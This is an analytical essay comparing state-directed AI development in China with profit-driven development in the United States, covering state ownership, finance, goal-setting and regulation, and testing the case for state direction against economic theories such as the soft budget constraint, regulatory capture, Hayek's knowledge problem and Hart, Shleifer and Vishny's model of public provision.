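# Does state-directed AI development serve the public better than profit-driven development? The arguments and the evidence

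## What the two models are, and how far China and the United States fit them

In state-directed AI development, a government sets the main goals for AI and steers firms towards them through planning, funding, purchases and rules, regardless of who owns the firms. In profit-driven development, private firms answerable to investors choose what to build, within the limits of law and competition. Writers who compare the two usually cite China as the example of state direction and the United States as the example of profit-driven development. Some of these writers, and some governments, hold that state direction serves the public better.

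Neither China nor the United States fits its model exactly. China's best-known AI companies are private businesses, and the US government has recently become a shareholder in some American companies. A comparison of "the Chinese model" with "the American model" therefore needs to specify which features of each country it is comparing.

### Four levers

People tend to use the label "state-directed" for four kinds of state involvement without distinguishing them. A state can own a firm's shares and hold votes in it. It can finance the firm by buying shares, lending, giving grants or paying for products. It can set the firm's goals by deciding what it builds and for which uses. It can also regulate the firm by limiting what it may do and punishing breaches. A state can do any one of these without the others.

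The European Union regulates AI strictly without directing it. Its 2024 AI Act, which binds all member states, restricts risky uses but lets companies decide what to make. The Chinese government, by contrast, has given Alibaba Cloud the job of developing AI for running cities, although *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) found no state shareholding in the company. Governments can also fund technology without taking a share in the companies that use it or telling them what to make. Apple and Google drew on microelectronics and internet research funded by American taxpayers, and chose their own products.

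AI development is state-directed when the state controls its goals. A state can gain that control through ownership, finance or regulation, but it may hold any of these powers without using them to control goals.

### China as investor, regulator and buyer

Cheng and Lim, legal scholars in Hong Kong and Singapore, dispute the common view that Chinese AI is commanded from the top. They read company constitutions, policy documents and procurement contracts, and sorted what they found into three roles that the state plays towards private firms: investor, regulator and procurer (buyer). A single role can involve more than one of the four levers. When the state buys an AI system, for example, it finances the firm by paying for the product and sets the firm a goal by specifying the product.

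The investor's role is smaller than outsiders tend to assume. Between 2017 and 2019 the government named 15 "AI National Champions" and gave each a field to develop: driverless vehicles for the search company Baidu, medical imaging for Tencent, speech technology for iFlytek. The state's average shareholding across the 15 was 6.17 percent in December 2024, and in ten of them it was zero. The stakes that did exist ranged from 0.56 percent of the security company Qihoo 360 to 41.6 percent of Hikvision, which makes surveillance cameras. (Cheng and Lim write in their text that the state holds equity in only three of the firms and a majority of Hikvision. Their own figures give five firms, and less than half of Hikvision.)

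The zeros also call for some caution, because Cheng and Lim counted shares in the parent company where it was listed. A fund under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, has bought small stakes in subsidiaries of Tencent and Alibaba. Such holdings, which lawyers call golden shares, are often about 1 percent of the equity but carry special rights, such as a veto over investment decisions or the appointment of executives.

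Ordinary minority stakes can also give the state a say in a company's strategy. When a subsidiary of the state-owned operator China Mobile bought into iFlytek, iFlytek set up a strategic committee with at least one director chosen by the subsidiary. The chairman and Communist Party secretary of a state holding company sits on the committee that advises the insurer Ping An on strategy and major investments. The state also has personal ties to companies in which it owns no stake. The heads of Tencent, Baidu and the online retailer JD.com have held seats in China's legislature or its national advisory body.

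This evidence shows that officials have access to the companies, but it shows much less about how they use it. Cheng and Lim argue that firms adjust their research and investment because they know what the leadership expects, without formal orders. That is plausible but hard to test from documents, because a firm following a political hint and one following its own commercial judgement may make the same investment.

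As regulator, the central government announces goals and leaves much of the work to provinces and cities, which compete for firms. Local officials have a personal stake, since their promotion depends partly on visible results in the sectors Beijing favours. Guizhou, a cool inland province with plenty of hydropower, has attracted data centres with cheap electricity and land. Shenzhen, home to large electronics and software companies, offers up to 500 million yuan a year (about $69 million) for research and training AI models. *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, an essay in American Affairs, reports that many cities also issue vouchers that typically cover 30 to 60 percent of the cost of renting computing power. Cities can also use subsidies to set goals for companies. Hangzhou, home of Alibaba, pays a company 1 million yuan for making a model open source and 5 million for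 a product with uses in manufacturing or heavy industry, according to the same essay.

Competition between cities can also loosen regulation. In 2022 Wuhan let Baidu run fully driverless taxis on public roads before China had national legislation on liability for the harm they cause. By 2024 Baidu had more than 400 of them there, and that year one hit a pedestrian, which set off a debate about safety and insurance. The food-delivery company Meituan began commercial drone trials in Shenzhen in 2021 and received national approval only in 2023. A later section covers China's written rules on AI, but how strict its regulation is depends on the city and the product.

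Cheng and Lim differ most from earlier research in how they see the state's role as a buyer. The economist Martin Beraja and colleagues had found that firms with public-security contracts went on to innovate more, including in commercial products, and attributed this largely to the firms' access to government surveillance data. Cheng and Lim looked at contracts, including one between the facial-recognition company Yitu and a railway police bureau that requires Yitu to hand over the source code of the custom-built system, keep no copies, return all data and delete whatever remains on its own machines. Another, for cloud services in Sichuan province, requires the telecoms company Huawei to return or destroy everything at the end of the project or pay a penalty of 30 percent of the contract's value.

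If the firms obey such terms, their later patents must have another source. Cheng and Lim suggest that police forces and city governments ask for customised products and pay the firms to invent them. The contracts are good evidence of what the parties agreed but weaker evidence of what happened afterwards. For that, Cheng and Lim rely on a few interviews, mostly anonymous, and they concede that informal data sharing may go on. Beraja's explanation is therefore in doubt, but nobody has refuted it.

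*China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) describes the same system with a different image, taken from an official slogan: "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show." In Yu's account, the stage consists of energy, computing power, chips and trained people. Officials plan power stations and data centres together, and since 2022 a national programme has moved computing work from the crowded east to western provinces with cheap land and electricity. State-linked data centres receive purchasing mandates and informal guidance to move away from the American chip supplier Nvidia, so that Chinese chipmakers can count on a minimum of demand. Beijing's vouchers also favour Chinese chips, refunding 40 percent of the cost of computing that uses them and 30 percent for computing that uses foreign ones.

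A government that decides where electricity goes and whose chips data centres buy shapes what companies can build, even before it gives them any instructions. Yu's image includes this influence, which a study of firms and their shareholders misses.

### Chinese AI policy since 2017

Several times in less than a decade, Beijing has changed how heavily it uses each policy tool. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, points out that the plan did not need new funding mechanisms because it redirected existing government venture capital funds towards AI. These funds use public money to buy stakes in young companies. Regulation was light, and local governments handed out subsidies.

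From 2020 to 2022 Chinese regulators cracked down on technology companies. They halted the stock-market launch of Ant Group, a payments firm, at the last minute, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices and opened an investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi just after it listed in the United States. State bodies took seats on the boards of some firms. The Cyberspace Administration, which had previously had little influence on AI policy, became the dominant regulator and wrote the first rules on recommendation algorithms.

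Then OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Chinese leaders saw that their companies had fallen behind. China's economy was also weak. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration published a draft regulation that developers could not realistically have met. Academics held roundtables and proposed changes, Baidu and others lobbied quietly, and the final version in July was softer.

Scholars disagree about how much influence companies have over Chinese technology policy. Liu and Tan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Authority. Unpacking China's Tech Policy through Sage-King Governance*, describe science policy since 1949 as the work of national leaders, with relatively little influence from market actors. Cheng and Lim describe companies that help to write the rules. The retreat of 2023 supports Cheng and Lim's view, at least for a period when the leadership badly needed the companies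 to succeed. Some of their other evidence is weaker. For example, Robin Li, the head of Baidu, used a seat in the national advisory body to propose friendlier rules for driverless cars in 2022, but this doesn't show that he influenced policy.

In early 2025, DeepSeek, a small company with links to a Chinese hedge fund, released a model that rivalled the best American ones. China's leaders welcomed technology founders to high-level Party meetings, and state firms and local governments rushed to adopt the model. Officials also tightened their control over DeepSeek, without needing to buy shares in it. The Carnegie Endowment cites reports that provincial authorities screened investors who wanted to meet the company's managers, and that some employees had surrendered their passports.

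Planning has since become more specific. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set a target of 70 percent integration of AI in six key areas by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, though it is unclear how anyone would measure "integration". In March 2026 the legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030 and mentions AI more than fifty times, nearly five times as often as the 2021 plan. The plan also centralises control over where companies may build data centres (Osaji, 2026, *China Is Running a Different AI Race*).

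The Carnegie Endowment interprets this history as a cycle in which Chinese leaders loosen control when they feel technologically weak and tighten it when they feel strong. The pattern fits, but it is based on four short periods in which much else changed, including a pandemic, a property slump and American limits on chip exports. A comparison with the United States therefore depends on the year chosen. In 2018 Chinese companies were booming under hardly any rules, but by 2021 the same companies were facing fines and investigations.

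### The United States

The leading American AI laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models, rely mainly on private capital. Google and Meta pay for AI largely out of profits from their other businesses. OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI grew on investors' money, in most cases long before they made a profit. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI projected losses of $44 billion from 2023 to 2029, and that xAI lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion. In mid-2026, Anthropic was on course for its first profitable quarter. "Profit-driven" here means that investors expect profits eventually and managers answer to those investors, even if the company is losing money now.

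Companies' legal duty to their shareholders is looser than people often suppose. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors owe duties of care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders. Courts rarely second-guess how a board tries to serve them, so directors can spend heavily on safety, or turn down a lucrative product, if they can connect the decision to the company's long-term value. They cannot openly put another goal above the shareholders' interest. In 2010 a Delaware court struck down a measure that the directors of Craigslist, the classified-advertising site, had adopted against a minority shareholder, eBay, to protect the site's community-minded culture. The judge held that directors of a for-profit company must aim to promote its value for stockholders.

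A public benefit corporation is a way around that limit. It is a for-profit company whose founding document names a public purpose. Its directors must weigh that purpose, the shareholders' financial interests, and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. Delaware has allowed the form since 2013. Anthropic and OpenAI both use it. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) gives the name of OpenAI's operating company as OpenAI Group PBC.

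The form allows directors to consider the public interest but gives the public little power over them. Delaware law requires directors to balance the three interests, but does not set the weight of each. They must also report to shareholders on the public purpose at least every two years. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement, and they must hold at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. A user harmed by a chatbot cannot invoke the company's public purpose in court. The form also gives the government no more power over these companies than it has over others.

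Washington does have other ways to influence AI development, and it has used them more in the past two years. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The government has also taken ownership stakes, so far mostly in firms that supply the materials and machines AI depends on. The Defense Department is now the largest shareholder in the rare-earth producer MP Materials, with 15 percent, according to CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*. Quartz lists the chipmaker Intel and nine quantum-computing firms among the other federal holdings. NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants* counts ten or more companies in total. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank whose estimate Lichtenberg quotes, counts roughly 20, including those in which the government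 holds golden shares or warrants, which are rights to buy shares later.

These purchases should not be read as Chinese-style state direction. Fortune's *The U.S. government invested 27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026) reports that the deal making the government a shareholder in Intel also removed conditions on an earlier $2.2 billion federal grant, including the government's right to reclaim money and to share in profits. The unlisted companies in which the government holds stakes make no public securities filings, so it is hard for outsiders to tell what influence, if any, the government bought.

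In the summer of 2026, a federal stake in the AI laboratories themselves was still only an idea. In June President Trump told reporters that the government might take shares in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been privately pitching something similar to officials, and by July was suggesting 5 percent of each leading company, according to Moon (2026), *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. Trump's version would be voluntary, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026), whereas Senator Bernie Sanders proposed taking half of the companies' stock by law. Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of potential AI stakes* predicts that no stake will probably ever materialise, but adds that companies find Trump hard to refuse.

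The US government also prefers voluntary cooperation when it regulates AI. An executive order of June 2, 2026 invited, but did not require, companies to submit advanced models for a 30-day government review before release. According to the *American Affairs* essay, the United States hesitates to regulate algorithms but slows the construction of power lines and data centres with permit requirements, while China regulates algorithms and subsidises construction. Private investors and local permitting authorities decide where most American data centres are built. Companies also influence the government. Cheng and Lim cite *Wall Street Journal* reporting that more than thirty former employees, advisers and investors of firms such as SpaceX, Tesla and the arms maker Anduril had taken posts since January 2025 in agencies that regulate those firms or buy from them.

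Both countries are hybrids, and their ownership structures are more alike than their reputations suggest. They differ most clearly in who sets the goals. Chinese leaders publish targets for the use of AI across the whole economy, and local officials advance their careers by meeting them. The United States has no comparable mandate to deploy AI, and its states do not compete over federal priorities the way Chinese provinces compete over national ones. The European Union belongs in the comparison because it shows most clearly that a government can regulate AI firmly while doing little to steer its development. Cheng and Lim add that the EU's fragmented market has made it hard for technology companies there to grow large.

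| Lever | China | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Mostly private; state minority stakes and golden shares in some firms | Private; federal stakes in some chip, mineral and quantum firms | Mostly private |
| Finance | Private capital, government funds, local subsidies and state purchases | Investors and company profits, with federal contracts and some federal equity | Private capital and public research money |
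| Goals | Central plans, which provinces and firms adapt | Firms, except where a federal buyer specifies the product | Firms |
| Regulation | Binding national rules; uneven local enforcement | General law and state laws; voluntary federal review of advanced models | Binding AI Act in all member states |

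## The argument for state direction, premise by premise

If China and the United States differ mainly in who sets the goals for AI, the choice between them depends on whose goals serve the public better. Supporters of the state's goals include a Chinese law professor, an American communist leader and commentators in China's state media. All distrust AI that companies build for profit, but they disagree about what should replace it.

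### How its advocates put the argument

Feng Xiang's *AI Will Spell The End Of Capitalism* appeared in spring 2018 in The WorldPost, a partnership of The Washington Post and the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank. Feng, a law professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, predicts that AI under market control will cause mass unemployment and make a few owners of data extremely rich, and that these owners will feel no duty towards the people they displace. Feng imagines them saying, "We are not an employment agency or a charity." The early signs Feng cites are Facebook's business model and the profits that Google and Apple kept offshore to avoid tax. China also has large private internet companies, but in Feng's view the state monitors them and they "do not regard themselves as above or beyond social control".

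Feng also makes two claims that most later advocates leave out. The first is that AI could make economic planning work, because with enough data and fast enough feedback, planners could allocate resources better than market prices do. The second is that the most advanced AI resembles nuclear and biochemical weapons, which only a strong and stable state can keep safe. Feng concludes that no private company should have exclusive possession of cutting-edge technology or core AI platforms.

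China has not taken this advice, since its leading AI companies are mostly private. The Chinese system Feng praises is therefore milder than the one Feng proposes, and we can't learn much from China's record about how full nationalisation would turn out. The American science-fiction writer David Brin (2018), who found the essay cogent but wrongheaded, read it as a case for control by a "paramount party-state". Feng mostly writes of "the state" and "social control", as if these meant control by society.

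Rossana Cambron, co-chair of the Communist Party USA, gave a more conditional version of the argument in Beijing in July 2025, at a ministerial meeting on dialogue between civilisations. *The AI dialectic*, the published text of the speech, argues that whether AI does good or harm depends on who controls it. A health system can use it to diagnose cancer early or to prolong illnesses that are profitable to treat. Cambron also argued that employers who automate for their shareholders leave workers without retraining, whereas socialist governments could retrain them.

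Cambron adds that "humanistic principles" must guide those governments, and asks for oversight by unions and scientists as well as democratic control of AI. China's ruling party faces no rival at elections, so it doesn't obviously meet that standard. Cambron names China's classrooms and public-sector innovations as models but gives no figures on what they have achieved.

Alex Lo, a columnist in Hong Kong, reports in *China's Confucian AI vs America's oligarchic version* (2026) that the American technology industry had announced more than 123,000 job cuts that year by early June, over 65 percent more than in the same period of 2025. Lo credits Chinese officials and bosses with a stronger sense of responsibility towards workers. The layoffs are evidence only about American employers, but Lo's comparison also depends on how Chinese employers behave, which a later section examines.

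Chinese state media put more weight on access. Xinhua's *China's AI models bring innovation, opportunities, not threats* (2026), a commentary by the state news agency, accuses some American technology giants of closing off their models to protect monopolies. Chinese companies, by contrast, release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and users have downloaded them more than 10 billion times. Evan Freidin's opinion piece in China Daily, *China's open-weight AI a boon for the world* (2026), contrasts a country that treats AI as "a tool accessible to all" with one that leaves it to an elite. People's Daily's *China advances global AI governance in a comprehensive manner* (2026) presents the choice as between a tool of monopoly and a public good.

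Download counts show that people want these models, which is some evidence of benefit. They are weaker evidence for state direction, because private companies such as Moonshot built the models. Xinhua also reports that Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta have asked American policymakers not to restrict open-weight models, so profit-seeking American companies see advantages in openness too. Crediting the Chinese state would require evidence that its officials caused the releases. Hangzhou's bonus for open-source models suggests that officials may contribute, but the bonus is small compared with the cost of training a leading model.

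Some of the official comparisons are even weaker. In Beijing Review's *Balancing capability and responsibility* (2026), Huang Ning and Wang Shuang describe a "people-centered" Chinese model and contrast the sectors in which China and the United States use AI. They say that the United States prioritizes scientific research and high-value sectors such as finance and healthcare. Their longer list for China includes manufacturing, transport, education and city government, but also finance and healthcare.

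### The four premises

These writers leave some steps unstated. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. AI serves the goals of whoever controls it.
2. Shareholders' goals depart from the public's.
3. A state can make firms follow other goals.
4. The state's goals are the public's.

It follows that AI will serve the public better if the state sets its goals. Cambron states the first premise almost in these words. Feng argues at length for the second and briefly for the third. For the fourth, Feng only describes what China's economic system "aims" to do, and the state media state what the government intends.

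The conclusion fails if any one of the four is false. The state media's favourite example casts doubt on the first, though it seems like common sense. A company that releases an open-weight model gives up most of its control over it, and the model then serves whoever downloads it, including fraudsters. China Daily's commentary concedes that open release carries a risk of misuse. Control can fail in closed systems as well. In his July 2026 speech in Shanghai, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) called for laws, monitoring and emergency response to keep AI under human control, which would be unnecessary if AI always did what its controllers wanted. Changing who owns a model makes little difference if nobody can reliably control what it does.

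Without the second premise, the state would have nothing to correct. Shareholders and the public sometimes want the same thing. For example, a company selling a translation app to people who can judge translations makes more money by translating well. The premise therefore needs to be checked for each product, and the next section covers the record.

The third premise is that the state can get companies to carry out its goals. Companies may meet even excellent goals only on paper, or spend public money on products that nobody uses. Two later sections examine how far Chinese regulation and investment have changed what companies do.

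If the fourth premise is false, state direction can leave people worse off than shareholder control would. The damage grows with the state's control over companies, because a government that controls them effectively can make them monitor its critics.

An advocate could fairly reply that the fourth premise is stronger than the argument requires. No government's goals match the public's exactly, and the argument needs only that the state's goals come closer than shareholders' goals do. That claim is more reasonable, and a later section tests it. But shareholders pursue their goals within the law, so the state's goals have to come closer to the public's than those of regulated companies do, not just those of companies that can do whatever they like.

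The Portuguese sociologist Boaventura de Sousa Santos doubts that either side deserves the public's trust. His *Between the USA-State Inc. and China's Party-State* (2026) argues that the United States and China lead two segments of one global capitalism. Multinational corporations dominate the American segment and the state serves them, while a state directed by the Communist Party dominates the Chinese segment. He considers democracy secondary in both. On this view, someone who objects to shareholder control has no particular reason to prefer control by Party officials.

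### What the first two premises support on their own

Many people accept the first two premises and reject one of the others. The premises they accept give them grounds for wanting companies to behave differently, but state direction is only one way to change that behavior. A government can forbid a practice, such as selling a chatbot to children without safeguards. It can tax a harm, so the company pays roughly what the harm costs other people. It can also make companies liable, so injured people can sue and managers consider the likely damages when they plan a product.

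All these remedies need a competent state, with officials who can recognise the harm and enforce the rule, and courts independent enough to rule against a powerful company. But they require less of a state than directing AI development does. To direct development, officials need to know what companies should build, not just which products are harmful, and they need to want it for the public's sake. The European Union's AI Act takes the less demanding approach of regulating harm.

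### Economic reasons for a larger state role

Economists have a well-developed explanation of why the second premise is often true, based on externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction. A company that skips a month of safety tests on a chatbot keeps the money it saves, while users and people who have never used it bear much of any harm. The company will therefore test less than the public would want, even if its managers are decent people.

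Some externalities would arise whoever owned the AI. A February 2026 working paper by the economist Daron Acemoglu and co-authors, which joseluischavezcalva summarises in *Knowledge Collapse*, describes one. In their model, moderately accurate AI makes people better off, but very accurate AI weakens their incentive to learn for themselves, and the shared stock of knowledge that depends on that learning collapses. Regulation that deliberately makes the AI's answers less accurate can prevent this. A ministry that gave everyone a free, very accurate assistant would cause the same collapse, so the model supports regulation but not state direction.

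Public goods give governments a different reason to step in. In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that suppliers can't easily withhold from people who don't pay. Flood warnings are an example, and private investors supply too few of them because they are hard to sell. China's AI weather-warning system, MAZU, fits the definition fairly well. Xinhua reports that weather services in more than 40 countries have used it.

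Chinese commentators who call AI as a whole a public good are using the term more loosely than economists do, to mean that everyone ought to benefit from it. A chatbot behind a subscription is an ordinary private good. An open-weight model comes close to the economists' definition, yet private companies in both countries give such models away, which the simple theory would not predict. Where the theory does justify a government role, that role is funding, and the government can pay for something like flood warnings without planning the rest of the industry.

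The economist Mariana Mazzucato makes a bolder case for the state in *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013). She argues that governments have done much more than repair market failures. They took the early risks behind the internet, satellite navigation and touch screens when private investors stayed away, and companies later collected the profits. She wants the state to invest with a purpose and keep a share of the returns. She often compares two American companies that borrowed with federal backing, the solar-panel maker Solyndra and the carmaker Tesla. Taxpayers absorbed the loss when Solyndra went bankrupt, but when Tesla succeeded they got their loan back with interest and no share in its growth.

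Edemilson Paraná, a sociologist at University College Dublin, applies similar reasoning to AI in *AI for the common good* (2026), published in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review. He argues that leading models draw on generations of publicly funded science, on creative work and on the data of everyday life, while a small number of corporations own the results. He thus accepts something very like the first two premises, but he says that treating AI as a common good does not require rejecting private enterprise. He suggests public or cooperative computing capacity, along with government purchases, regulation and investment to reduce dependence on a few suppliers.

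Mazzucato and Paraná make a good case that the public should get some of the money, but this doesn't establish that governments should set goals. A government could collect its return through taxes or non-voting shares and leave managers to choose the products. Mazzucato also wants governments to set broad missions, and that part of her argument depends on the third and fourth premises.

### Economic reasons against it

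The Hungarian economist János Kornai studied why state-run economies performed badly. He found that loss-making state enterprises never shut down because the government always rescued them, and he called this the soft budget constraint. Gérard Roland, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Janos Kornai and the soft budget constraint* (2021), explains that managers who expect a rescue pay little attention to prices and keep demanding more materials, which causes shortages throughout the economy.

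Governments find it hard to stop rescuing firms because each rescue can be sensible on its own. Suppose a city has put 100 million yuan into a chipmaker that is failing. Another 50 million would let the company finish a product worth 60 million. The first 100 million is gone either way, so the city gains 10 million by paying. But it would never have started the project if it had known it would spend 150 million to get 60 million. Managers can foresee the rescue, so they have little reason to avoid such projects.

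Private backers face the same calculation. *The Soft Budget Constraint*, a journal article on Kornai's idea, includes rescues by creditors in its definition, and Kornai, Maskin and Roland (2002) note in *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* that economists also apply the concept to market economies. Governments differ in degree, because they can usually find more money when a private investor might run out, and they have jobs and reputations to protect as well as their investment. American AI laboratories have lost billions of dollars, but losses alone don't show a soft budget, since investors who expect large profits later may have sound reasons to keep funding them. The budget is soft if the funding continues once the prospects turn bad.

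The second objection is capture, in which officials come to serve the companies they are supposed to control. The American economist George Stigler set out the theory in 1971. A rule may be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to one company and only a few cents to each member of the public, so the company hires lobbyists and the public barely notices. Capture threatens ordinary regulation too, as Baidu's quiet lobbying in 2023 and the movement of staff between American technology companies and federal agencies suggest. State direction gives companies more to gain from capture, because officials also hand out contracts, cheap electricity and investment. A government that owns shares in a company also loses money when it regulates that company strictly.

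The third objection comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that central planners can never gather the knowledge they need. Much of it exists only in the heads of people on the spot, such as a mechanic who knows which machine is about to fail or a shopkeeper who can tell what customers will want next week. *Would AI enabled communism work*, in Khaleej Times, quotes Hayek's description of it as "knowledge of the kind which by its nature cannot enter into statistics". Market prices let people act on such knowledge without reporting it to anyone.

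Feng's claim about planning directly answers Hayek, and it no longer looks eccentric. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that powerful AI could weaken Hayek's knowledge problem by turning unwritten know-how into a form others can use and by letting central decision-makers process far more information. Goldfarb describes their model in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*: a headquarters deals with local entrepreneurs whose private knowledge gradually becomes available to it. Decisions that once had to be made locally can then move to the centre.

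The headquarters could equally be a planning ministry or a corporation. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and they find early evidence largely consistent with this. They also warn that concentrated economic power can lead to concentrated political power. Their work supports both Feng's fear of an AI oligopoly and his hope for planning, but it also gives a reason to worry about whoever ends up at the centre.

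AI also does little to solve one part of Hayek's problem. A planner's computer can only use what people report, and people distort their reports when they have something at stake. For example, Chinese local officials whose careers depend on meeting Beijing's targets for AI "integration" have an incentive to overstate their progress, and better data analysis does not remove that incentive.

But Hayek's objection applies more strongly to Feng's planned economy than to present-day China. Xi credits the country's progress to the interplay of "an efficient market and a well-functioning government", and Chinese AI companies compete for customers, staff and money. Officials push them towards certain sectors and chips without setting their prices or production quotas. That requires much less knowledge than running an economy, though officials still have to guess which technologies will matter.

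### When a government should do the work itself

All these objections are about whether the state is better or worse in general. In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) asked the narrower question of which services a government should provide with its own employees and which it should pay a contractor to provide. Their main example was prisons. They added that any regulation works like an incomplete contract with the regulated company, so their reasoning also applies to AI firms that a government regulates but does not own.

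A contract is incomplete when it can't specify everything that matters. A prison contract can fix the number of meals, but it can't describe every situation in which a guard may use force. The prison's owner decides whatever the contract doesn't cover. Hart and colleagues call this power the residual right of control, and their results depend on who holds it.

In the model, a manager can put effort into cutting costs, which lowers quality, and into raising quality. A contractor controls the prison, so it can cut costs without approval and keep the whole saving. To profit from better quality, it has to negotiate a higher price with the government, and the two split the gain equally. A public employee needs the government's approval for both kinds of change. The government weighs savings against damage to quality, and the employee receives only part of the net gain.

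How large a part depends on how easily the government could replace the employee and carry out the idea without them. Hart and colleagues write λ for the fraction of the gain that would be lost without the employee. The two sides bargain over that fraction and split it, so the employee gets λ/2. Let *c* be the saving from a cost cut, *b* the damage to quality, *q* the value of a quality improvement after production costs, and *e* and *i* the effort that each change takes. The three parties then weigh different things:

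- Society gains *c* − *b* + *q* − *e* − *i*.
- The contractor gains *c* + *q*/2 − *e* − *i*.
- The public employee gains (λ/2)(*c* − *b* + *q*) − *e* − *i*.

The contractor's line leaves out the damage *b*, which is why contractors cut costs too eagerly. The public employee takes the damage into account but receives such a small share of any gain that the effort is often not worth making.

Suppose one change saves 10, reduces quality by 8 and takes effort worth 3, for a net loss to society of 1. Another change improves quality by 20 and takes effort worth 8, for a net gain of 12.

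| Who runs the service | The cost cut | The quality improvement | Society's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | Receives 10 for effort of 3; makes it | Receives 10 for effort of 8; makes it | 11 |
| Public employee, λ = 0.6 | Would receive 0.6; does not make it | Would receive 6; does not make it | 0 |
| Public employee, λ = 1 | Would receive 1; does not make it | Receives 10; makes it | 12 |

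The contractor makes a harmful cut but still serves society far better than the replaceable employee, because the value of the improvement far outweighs the harm. If the government cannot replace the employee, public provision does slightly better than contracting out. If no improvement were possible, the result would be 0 with either kind of employee and −1 with the contractor. Hart and colleagues reach the same conclusions in general form. Contracting out is best where cost cuts do little harm to quality, or where there is little to cut and public employees have weak incentives. Public provision is best where the harm from cuts nearly equals the savings and either innovation matters little or public employees have good reason to innovate.

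The model leaves out cuts that do more damage than they save, although Hart and colleagues accept that these can happen. If the damage in the example were 15 instead of 8, then under the model's bargaining rule the government would pay the contractor to drop the cut. The contractor would want at least the 10 it was about to save, and the two would split the remaining 5 evenly, for a payment of 12.5. Quality would be preserved, but the contractor would have spent effort finding a harmful cut in order to be paid for not making it. The government can make this bargain only if it notices the cut, which the model assumes it always does. With software, it may learn of a cut only after people have been hurt.

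The evidence on prisons was thin in 1997, but it was consistent with the model. Private prisons were perhaps 10 percent cheaper, mainly because they paid guards less. In a comparison of three Tennessee prisons over fifteen months, the private one reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, while the two public ones reported 21 and 51. The state's evaluators cautioned that the prisons may have recorded injuries differently. At an immigration detention centre in New Jersey, the contractor ESMOR hired former warehouse guards, who ran away when a riot broke out in 1995 and called the police from a pay phone. ESMOR had also broken parts of its contract outright. The federal agency in charge had done little about it, and a state that can't enforce a contract will also struggle to direct an industry.

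Through most of the analysis, Hart and colleagues assume the fourth premise, that the government wants what society wants. When they relax it, the answer depends on what is wrong with the politicians. Corrupt politicians privatise too much, because a company will pay a bribe for a profitable contract, whereas few people would pay for a public job they could lose the next day. Politicians who reward supporters with jobs keep too much in public hands.

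### Which AI products fit which case

Hart and colleagues thought governments should buy weapons from private makers, because a contract can specify how a weapon must perform and innovation is very valuable. The same reasoning seems to apply to translation and transcription software for government offices. Officials can test its accuracy before they pay, and the technology improves so quickly that a ministry's own version would soon be out of date.

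A system that decides who receives welfare benefits, or estimates whether a prisoner will reoffend, is more like a prison. The people it assesses can't switch to another provider. A supplier can save money by checking less carefully for wrongful refusals, and it is hard to define every kind of error in a contract. That favours keeping such systems in public hands, or at least giving officials the power to inspect and change them. The case for public control is weaker than for prisons, because better software could prevent many wrong decisions and a public agency may be slow to develop it.

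Governments can also obtain residual control without running the company themselves. Yitu's contract with the railway police, for example, gives the police the source code, so they can alter the system without Yitu's consent. A golden share with a veto gives a government similar control over the decisions it covers. In the model, these arrangements move a private company part of the way towards public ownership, so they should restrain harmful cost-cutting but may also weaken the company's incentive to improve its products.

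Most AI products go straight to consumers, so the model's basic set-up, in which the government is the only buyer, doesn't apply to them. Hart and colleagues point out that private suppliers face exactly the right incentives if customers can judge quality and competition is perfect. A programmer finds out quickly whether an AI model writes working code, and can switch to another if it doesn't. But a patient can't easily tell whether a chatbot's medical advice was sound, and a parent may not notice for months that a companion chatbot is harming their teenager. Competition protects people less in such cases, which strengthens the argument for public rules.

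Feng's comparison with nuclear weapons, which Hart and colleagues also discuss, is relevant again for the most capable models. Hart and colleagues argue for keeping an arsenal in public hands because a government can dismiss a general on suspicion, but would have to wait for a private owner to clearly breach the contract, by which time it might be too late. If some AI systems become dangerous enough, the same reasoning supports giving a government the power to step in early. But it supports much less than Feng wants. Hart and colleagues would have the state control how its weapons are used but let private companies design them, and their argument gives no reason to put a state in charge of translation apps.

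## What profit-driven development has done for and to the public

The argument for state direction depends on the premise that what is good for shareholders is often bad for everyone else. American AI companies now have a long enough record to test that premise, and the record includes large gains as well as harms.

### What users have gained

American companies make the most capable AI models, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind. More than a billion people use AI, many of them without paying. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that 800 million people use ChatGPT alone each week. OpenAI's heavy losses include the cost of serving people who pay nothing, so investors have paid for part of this use.

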